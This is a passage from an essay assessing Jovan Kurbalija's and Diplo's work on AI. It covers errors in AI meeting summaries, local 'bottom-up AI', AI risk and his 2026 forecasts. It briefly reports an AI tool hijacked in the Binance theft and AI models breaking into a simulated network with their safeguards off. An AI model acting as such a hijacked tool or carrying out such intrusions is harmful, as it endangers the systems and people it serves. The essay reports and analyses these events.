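The most worrying errors are about whether the speakers agreed. According to the analysis, both support governments' right to regulate online content in their own territory, but only Kurbalija argued for this. Herring had mentioned a scandal over AI-made images, and she later declined to discuss the dispute between the EU and the United States. The analysis also lists AI's environmental impact as a point of disagreement, but Herring brought up a Finnish scheme to heat homes with waste heat from servers, and Kurbalija welcomed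 it as a way to reduce the damage.

These errors do little harm in a friendly interview, but in the record of a negotiation, mixing up speakers could turn one state's question into another state's position. A tidied quotation could drop the condition attached to an offer, and an omitted reservation could make a text look closer to adoption than it was. Small differences in wording often change the meaning. When states replaced "scientific consensus" with "scientific understanding" in the Global Digital Compact, a summary that treated the two as synonyms would have missed the change. Reporting agreement where there was none is probably the worst error, because delegates decide whom to approach and what to concede partly based on who agrees with whom.

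Formal UN meetings eventually have an official record. The UN also publishes automatic transcripts, but warns in *General Assembly* (2025) that they are not official records. Diplo's reports, however, are meant for diplomats to use before the official record comes out, and informal consultations often have no official record at all.

One webinar can't establish an error rate. Software has more trouble with two people talking freely than with a prepared speech, and human records contain mistakes too. Gavrilović argued that Diplo's transcripts were more complete than the IGF's captions because a captioner cannot type every word, and she is probably right. The captions of her own session give the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's name as "Danielle Feneman". But unlike a garbled name, a fluent sentence about an agreement that never happened is likely to go unnoticed.

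### Diplo's reply on errors and confidentiality

At the 2024 IGF session, a participant from the Center for European Policy Analysis asked how Diplo dealt with hallucination, the tendency of language models to invent things. Kurbalija said that some hallucination was inevitable and that diplomats should have the final say. To reduce hallucination, Diplo's staff can lower the model's "temperature", a setting that controls how much its output varies, though he warned that the answers then lose detail. The system also uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages and the model answers from them. He said hallucination was "almost impossible" with knowledge graphs. He had not noticed any himself and asked the audience to report it if they did.

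These techniques suit a chatbot that answers questions across thousands of pages. They are less effective against the mistakes in the webinar report, where the software was summarising a single conversation and had the transcript. A knowledge graph can make a mistake look more precise, because it will link a misattributed claim to the wrong person.

At a debate Diplo held in 2023, Singapore's ambassador Umej Bhatia wanted diplomats to check AI reports for mistranslations and double meanings, and warned that AI-written text can sound authoritative without having any substance (Höne, *Will AI take over diplomatic reporting (WebDebate #56 summary)*). Diplo published a human-written summary of the debate as well as the AI-generated reports.

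Diplo does not appear to have published an accuracy test or a correction policy. Digital Watch's *The 80th session of the UN General Assembly (UNGA 80)* gives an email address for corrections, which is useful but leaves readers to find the errors. When a professor from South Korea asked whether Diplo would disclose its settings, Kurbalija promised a link to the models it used and mentioned a research paper, but the paper was about the ethics of developing AI. Digital Watch also advertises "accurate transcripts", which is hard to reconcile with the warnings printed under them.

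A basic test would take little effort. Staff could check a random sample of reports against the recordings, and a simple program could flag every quotation that doesn't match the transcript. The case for testing is stronger if Diplo intends to sell the service. Kurbalija said in 2024 that there was pressure to commercialise it, and that a start-up in Geneva would probably offer it to the UN, the EU and governments.

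Diplo says institutions should run their own AI to protect confidentiality. Kurbalija argues that a foreign ministry using an outside provider's system passes its knowledge to that provider, whereas a model on the ministry's own server keeps the knowledge inside. A participant at Diplo's 2025 event made a similar proposal for international organisations. According to Digital Watch's account, an in-house model would be easy and cheap to build, and the obstacle is committees and approval chains.

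This argument is a good one when meetings are closed, but it matters little for sessions that anyone can watch online. Diplo follows it only in part. Kurbalija roughly estimated that Diplo has close to 500 API connections, which let programs exchange data with outside services, and he called such connections potential "backdoors" for attackers. Running a system in-house also doesn't make its summaries more accurate.

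### Learning about AI by building it

Diplo launched its AI Campus in 2024 to bring together its AI training for diplomats and staff of international organisations. The programme includes courses on writing prompts and AI governance, as well as simulated negotiations on the Global Digital Compact. Senior officials can attend briefings of 60 to 90 minutes on how AI works and what it means for policy. Bulgaria's Diplomatic Institute and Montenegro's public broadcaster have each hosted one.

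The best-known course is the AI Apprenticeship, in which participants learn about AI by building an application. Kurbalija says that anyone can build an AI agent in five minutes but needs at least two months to build a good one. Diplo's *AI Apprenticeship online course* (2025) describes an eight-week edition that cost €990 and required four to six hours of study a week. Partial scholarships were available for people from developing countries. Each participant chose a topic, such as an area of digital policy, and built a chatbot about it.

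The course has three modules, each with a week of theory and a week of practice. Participants begin by writing prompts and assembling a set of documents for their chatbot. They then study neural networks and learn to fine-tune a model and review its answers. In the last module they examine AI agents and hallucinations, and improve the chatbot with comments from users. Participants who see their chatbot invent an answer have good reason to check other AI summaries.

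Some of the teaching involves no computers. At a training session linked to the 2026 WTO ministerial meeting in Yaoundé, participants held strings representing the vector for the word "diplomacy", according to Digital Watch's *14th WTO Ministerial Meeting*. A vector is the long list of numbers that a language model uses to represent a word or part of a word.

Kurbalija writes in *How to train diplomats for the AI era?* that forty people took the Apprenticeship between October and December 2024. Diplo ran three editions in 2025, including one for international organisations in Geneva, but its enrolment and completion figures for that year combine all its online courses. The course page prints five favourable reviews, including from officials at the World Health Organization and the Swiss foreign ministry, which helps fund Diplo. Diplo chose these reviews, and they contain little information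 about what participants did afterwards. The number of chatbots still in use a year later would be more informative.

Digital Watch's *Diplo Academy redefines diplomatic training with AI* reports that 75% of Diplo's online learners in 2024 came from developing and least developed countries. In 2025, the share fell to 64%. No evidence links this fall to the Apprenticeship, but a breakdown of its participants by country would show how many come from the small and developing states that Diplo set out to serve.

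## What does Kurbalija mean by "AI humanism", and how do his forecasts hold up?

AI humanism, which Kurbalija also writes as "humAInism", is his project to keep human knowledge, choice and dignity at the centre of AI policy. His main practical proposal is that people and institutions build small AI systems on their own knowledge instead of handing it to a few large companies. He considers those companies' power a more pressing problem than superintelligent AI. His case for local AI is good where confidentiality matters, but a local system still depends on whoever developed the underlying model. His forecasts for 2026 were wrong about how much AI would improve, but more accurate about markets, security and politics.

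### The search for a new social contract

Kurbalija presented the HumAInism project at the IGF on 27 November 2019, three years before ChatGPT. In the first part, according to Digital Watch's *HumAInism project* (2019), AI would help people manage the complexity of AI regulation, while humans made the final decisions. In the second, technology companies would spend about six months feeding human knowledge into neural networks to see what "new social contract" for the digital age the networks would produce. Social scientists would then discuss the results.

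In political philosophy, a social contract is an agreement, real or imagined, under which people accept common rules. A text from a neural network is at most a proposal for one, because nobody has consented to it, and its content depends heavily on the training material. When the audience asked how Kurbalija would choose that material objectively, he replied that complete objectivity was impossible and that the project would rely on transparency. He also wanted partners to write down oral traditions, so that the networks would not learn only from cultures with large libraries. He said the exercise would still have been useful if the outcome was unwelcome, which is reasonable for an experiment but means that very few results could count as failure.

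Petru Dumitriu, a Romanian diplomat and senior fellow of Diplo, replied in *Artificial intelligence (AI) and the human condition*. He called the project wise but doubted that a social contract was the place to start. He wanted first to redefine the human condition, since people were about to delegate some specifically human functions to algorithms. He listed five dangers:

- People who never need to learn a language, memorise anything or find their own way may stop using their brains.
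- A majority of users may come to depend on a shrinking minority of programmers.
- Technologies with good purposes often end up as weapons, so governance should deal with the dangers before anyone advertises the benefits.
- Those who control AI may become a new totalitarian power.
- Algorithms may take the place of God and leave people spiritually empty.

Dumitriu's fear of programmers has held up worst. As Kurbalija noted in January 2026, programmers were among the first to see AI automate their work, and power now seems to lie with the companies that own the systems. The fear about lost mental skills has held up better, and Kurbalija has since made it one of his themes.

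### Knowledge, power and local AI

In 2019 Kurbalija wanted technology companies to put as much human knowledge as possible into AI, for an open experiment. By 2023 he was warning about companies that gathered it for themselves. At that year's IGF he proposed "bottom-up AI", meaning small systems that a person, institution or community builds and controls locally, and cautioned against turning knowledge into a commodity, according to Digital Watch's *Bottom-up AI and the Right to be Humanly Imperfect* (2023). His argument has three premises:

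1. AI systems capture knowledge, meaning people's insight and judgement, as well as data.
2. Whoever holds that knowledge gains power over other people's choices.
3. Small, locally controlled systems are feasible and affordable.

He concludes that people, companies and governments should build their own.

Kurbalija illustrates the first premise with software that summarises an online meeting. In the January 2026 webinar that Digital Watch transcribed, he called data just "ingredients" and said that the software also captures the participants' insights and reflections. sn scratchpad's *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, part of a blog on companies in an AI-driven economy, raises a similar worry about business, describing models that can "continuously absorb the expertise of humans and organizations and commoditize it".

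The premise is broadly right but needs qualifying. Providers don't necessarily train their models on what customers send them, and many business contracts forbid it. Much of a good diplomat's judgement is also never entered into a computer. A summary may record that an ambassador rejected a clause, but not that an experienced colleague could tell she was bluffing. A ministry that shares its notes still has them, but it loses exclusive possession of its knowledge and perhaps, over time, the habit of working things out for itself.

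The second premise is weaker. In *How can we deal with AI risks?*, written a week after the UK's November 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, Kurbalija predicted that within five to ten years a few companies could control "all the AI knowledge" and so dominate business and politics. In Digital Watch's *Kurbalija*, an account of his interview with the Geneva broadcaster Léman Bleu, he warned that companies could privatise people's collective knowledge and sell it back to them.

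But his most concrete case of corporate power has little to do with knowledge. A man in Serbia had built a business on YouTube, and YouTube removed his channel. The company ignored him, and his government could not help. YouTube had this power because it controlled his access to an audience, whether or not it had learned anything from his videos. AI companies likewise have computers, capital and customers as well as other people's knowledge. Keeping knowledge at home would not reduce those other advantages. Kurbalija's 2023 proposal to use competition law against AI monopolies would address them more directly.

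His term "techno-slavery" belongs to this second premise. When Herring, his interviewer, asked him about "techno-feudalism", he answered that the risk was worse, because feudal peasants at least had some agency. He defined slavery as having no right to choose and no respect for one's dignity. He thought people might reach that condition by passing all their knowledge to large systems.

"Techno-slave" is too strong a term, because most people can stop using a chatbot or switch to another, whereas an enslaved person cannot leave. Kurbalija also said that with an AI wholly under his control, he could decide that he no longer wanted free will, and that this would be his personal decision. If so, delegating choices does not in itself make someone a techno-slave. But a person who freely picks ChatGPT has also made a personal decision. The best reason to treat the two cases differently is that after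 years of use, a person's records, habits and work may be so tied to one company's system that leaving is no longer realistic. This lock-in is a serious problem, but "dependence" describes it better than "slavery".

### Are local systems good enough?

Kurbalija's third premise, which he repeats in much the same words, is that bottom-up AI is technically feasible, financially affordable and ethically desirable. He gave the ethical reason in a session captioned in the Internet Governance Forum's *Intelligent machines and society* (2024), where he said that the knowledge AI codifies "defines our dignity".

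Over Christmas 2025, Kurbalija analysed his own writing to argue that giant AI systems are unnecessary. He found that he used three to four thousand different words and about 30 ways of framing an issue. He asked why he would need a huge platform when a small AI could be an extension of his thinking. But a short list of framings doesn't show that the thinking within them is simple.

A small model can easily search a ministry's archive or answer students' questions about a course, but it may not be good enough for difficult analysis, especially in a negotiation where the other side has a better model. By late 2026, the best models that anyone could download were some months behind the leading closed ones, and many were too large for an ordinary office to run. Kurbalija has called DeepSeek's Chinese model "compact", but the version that made the company famous in early 2025 had 671 billion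 parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. DeepSeek also released much smaller versions, which were less capable. Diplo itself combines in-house models with those of OpenAI and Google.

Besides keeping notes confidential, local control prevents some kinds of dependence, since nobody can withdraw a model that a ministry has already downloaded. The ministry still depends on a foreign developer for the next version, on a chipmaker for hardware and on its own technicians for security. It also inherits whatever biases the developer trained into the model. A mission with three diplomats may find this harder to manage than a contract with a provider.

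As a fallback for those who cannot build their own AI, Kurbalija proposes common technical standards that would let users move their material between OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. This may well be the better proposal for small states, because it would give them bargaining power without having to run their own servers. Even Diplo doesn't offer this kind of portability yet. When Herring asked whether the systems that participants build in Diplo's course were interoperable, Kurbalija said they were, but only within Diplo's own system.

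Kurbalija said a slow entry into AI could prove a blessing for poorer countries. If he were prime minister of "Ruritania", he would spend on schools, open-source platforms and preserving local knowledge. He cited a "Pareto paradox", in which 80% of AI investment goes to hardware and brings only marginal improvement, but he gave no data for those proportions. It makes sense for a small country to save money by downloading a large model instead of training its own, but this doesn't show that adopting AI late is better.

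### The right to be humanly imperfect

Kurbalija argues that discussion of AI and human rights has become repetitive in its focus on bias and ethics. He wants more attention to rights that concern people's knowledge, education and dignity, including a right "to be humanly imperfect, not to be optimized". He thinks AI policy should protect human life and dignity and let people realise their potential. He traces these aims to the Enlightenment and the major religions, which put human beings at the centre.

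Others have reached similar positions. Big Medium's *AI and democracy* singles out an essay on the "right to resist optimization" by Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, from a collection on humanist AI. At the May 2026 launch of Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI, Rowlands (2026) described human limits as part of how people learn compassion and generosity.

Kurbalija's idea is unfinished as a legal right, because he has not said who would owe what to whom. It makes most sense as a limit on how institutions judge people. A plausible version would protect people from constant machine measurement, such as software that marks down a call-centre worker for every pause, but it could not sensibly protect all imperfection, since a patient has good reason to want a surgeon's mistakes caught.

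### What does he say about AI risk?

In his 2023 essay, Kurbalija divided AI risks by when they might occur. The short-term risks were job losses, fake content, cyberattacks, misuse in education and loss of human agency. The medium-term risk was monopolies over knowledge. The long-term risks were "existential threats", in which AI might turn from servant to master and endanger humanity's survival. He wanted governments to deal with all of these, and complained that the Bletchley Declaration concentrated on the long term and left out the medium term.

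He was more dismissive in *From Hammurabi to ChatGPT* (2025). He called for "vigilance, not hysteria" and argued that existing law on liability, discrimination and copyright could handle most harms from AI. He also defined the precautionary principle as "acting only when risks are very likely to occur". The principle usually means nearly the opposite, that governments should not wait for certainty before acting against serious or irreversible harm. A 5% chance of catastrophe would justify action under the usual definition but not under his. In 2023, by contrast, he had recommended precaution as a tool for dealing with unknowns.

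In January 2026 a participant asked Kurbalija whether superintelligence might replace people. He said it might exist one day, but he was "a bit skeptical" and didn't know whether there was a risk of extinction. He compared the debate to distracting a crying baby. He said governments should deal first with what is already happening to jobs and education, and keep extinction "on the radar". The main issue for him was whether the people who own and develop AI would rule everyone else.

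Kurbalija neither denies nor estimates the risk of extinction, and he ranks it below present harms and concentrated power. He says little about loss of control as a technical problem. When he compares AI to a hammer or a horse, he assumes that someone controls it. Dumitriu made a similar assumption openly when he wrote that "good faith programming" could prevent a rebellion by AI. But developers acting in good faith can still train a system that behaves in ways they did not intend.

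Researchers who put catastrophe first would dispute this assumption. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* quotes a 2014 warning by the physicist Stephen Hawking and the AI researchers Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell. They accepted that AI's short-term impact depends on who controls it, but added that the long-term impact "depends on whether it can be controlled at all". Who owns a system matters much less if its owners cannot control it. Bottom-up AI would not help and could make matters worse, because nobody can recall a dangerous model once thousands of people have copies.

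A researcher at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, adds in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) that extinction is irreversible and would make other efforts at resilience meaningless. This is a particular problem for Kurbalija's legal approach, which takes Hammurabi's code as its model for AI law. The code punished a builder after a house had fallen. Liability can deter carelessness, but enforcing it requires survivors and a working court.

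This reply shows that "I don't know" is a poor reason to wait, though neither it nor a long list of worried experts establishes how likely extinction is. Kurbalija's stronger point is that distant dangers might draw attention away from present ones, but his main evidence, the wording of the Bletchley declaration, is thin. Brauner and Chan answer in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that work on AI's current problems could also help to prevent extinction. Audits, incident reports and developer liability would plausibly serve both purposes, and Kurbalija supports the last of these.

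### The forecasts for 2026

Kurbalija made his forecasts on 8 January 2026. Digital Watch's *Looking ahead* (2026), Diplo's newsletter version from the same week, leaves out his forecasts about AI agents, the investment bubble and the limits of language models, which were among the easiest to check.

| Forecast | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Large language models have reached a plateau | Failed |
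| AI agents will not be the critical development | Failed on ability; unclear on adoption |
| AI becomes a commodity | Partly right, but too vague to settle |
| The bubble will not burst as in 2000 or 2008 | Held so far |
| Connections between AI tools are a neglected security risk | Risk supported; "neglected" overstated |
| Governance will not advance | Held for UN talks, by his own standard |
| Americans' scepticism about AI will matter in the midterms | Probably held |

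Kurbalija's worst forecast was that AI would plateau. He said that language models had run into conceptual and mathematical limits, and that more Nvidia chips would not produce better answers. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of such models, took a similar view in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, where he wrote of diminishing returns from making models larger. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, The Decoder (May 2026) reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, followed in November. In December, another OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, according to GeekRadar (December 2026) in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré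 claim hinges on one sphere*. Better training methods may explain part of this progress, so it doesn't prove that chips alone were enough, but it plainly contradicts Kurbalija's claim that AI was not getting "substantively better".

He expected agents, AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps, to be useful but not revolutionary. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) that the two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. Conditions favoured the models, since the testers had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the comparison of AI to a hammer. In mathematics, Axiom Math reported in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026) that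 dozens of agents under human direction took 24 days to produce a computer-checked version of a proof of about 15,000 pages.

Kurbalija doubted agents because he thought organisations change slowly. That may still be true of foreign ministries, and neither result tests it. He was wrong to treat slow adoption as a reason to expect little from the technology itself.

To support his forecast that AI would become a commodity, Kurbalija pointed to Apple, which he said had slowed work on its own language model because so many already existed. Marcus likewise thought that hardly any company had a technical advantage others could not copy. Many models are now interchangeable for summaries and routine questions, but the most capable ones are not. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, never broke into the institute's network. Kurbalija gave no price or market share that would confirm his forecast,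 so he could claim to be right in almost any market.

Kurbalija's forecast about the AI bubble had held up as of early December 2026. *Nine AI predictions for 2026* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, had called a crash "highly likely". The Nasdaq fell 5.5% on 5 November, to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (November 2026). An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (December 2026). These losses are heavy but much smaller than the Nasdaq's 78% fall between 2000 and 2002, and Kurbalija had allowed for "small bursts".

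Kurbalija's reasoning was weaker than his forecast. He argued that the bubble was too big to burst because a collapse could bring down the world economy. That explains why governments would try to prevent a crash, but not why they would succeed, and the housing bubble that led to the 2008 crisis burst even though it was enormous too.

Kurbalija's warning about backdoors in the connections between AI tools and other software looks more credible after the theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October. Binance's investigation found that the thieves had hijacked an AI tool, among other steps. The tool was Binance's own, and the security executive Ori Segal considered it the only new element in the attack, according to The Jerusalem Post (November 2026), in *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. This supports the general warning about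 connected AI, though not necessarily the specific one about links to outside providers. It also counts somewhat against bottom-up AI, since owning the tool did not protect Binance. Security researchers had discussed attacks through connected AI tools for years, so Kurbalija was wrong to call the subject "completely under the radar".

He predicted that governance would bring many events but no real progress. He judged progress by whether governments could protect people's digital interests, as in the case of the man who lost his YouTube channel. The first Global Dialogue in July gave nobody a new right or remedy, so by that standard he was right about the UN talks, though someone who counts a new annual forum as progress would disagree.

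He also made a forecast about what he called "geo-emotions". He cited an Ipsos survey in which 38% of Americans were enthusiastic about AI, compared with about 80% of people in China. He expected the gap between a sceptical public and an enthusiastic industry to be important in the US midterm elections, though probably not decisive. In November, the AI and software blog Willison (2026) quoted the technology journalist Nilay Patel, who argued in a podcast episode called "Big Tech lost big in the 2026 election" that the costs were too high and the benefits were not real. Patel's argument fits Kurbalija's forecast, but it is one commentator's reading, and voter surveys would be better evidence.
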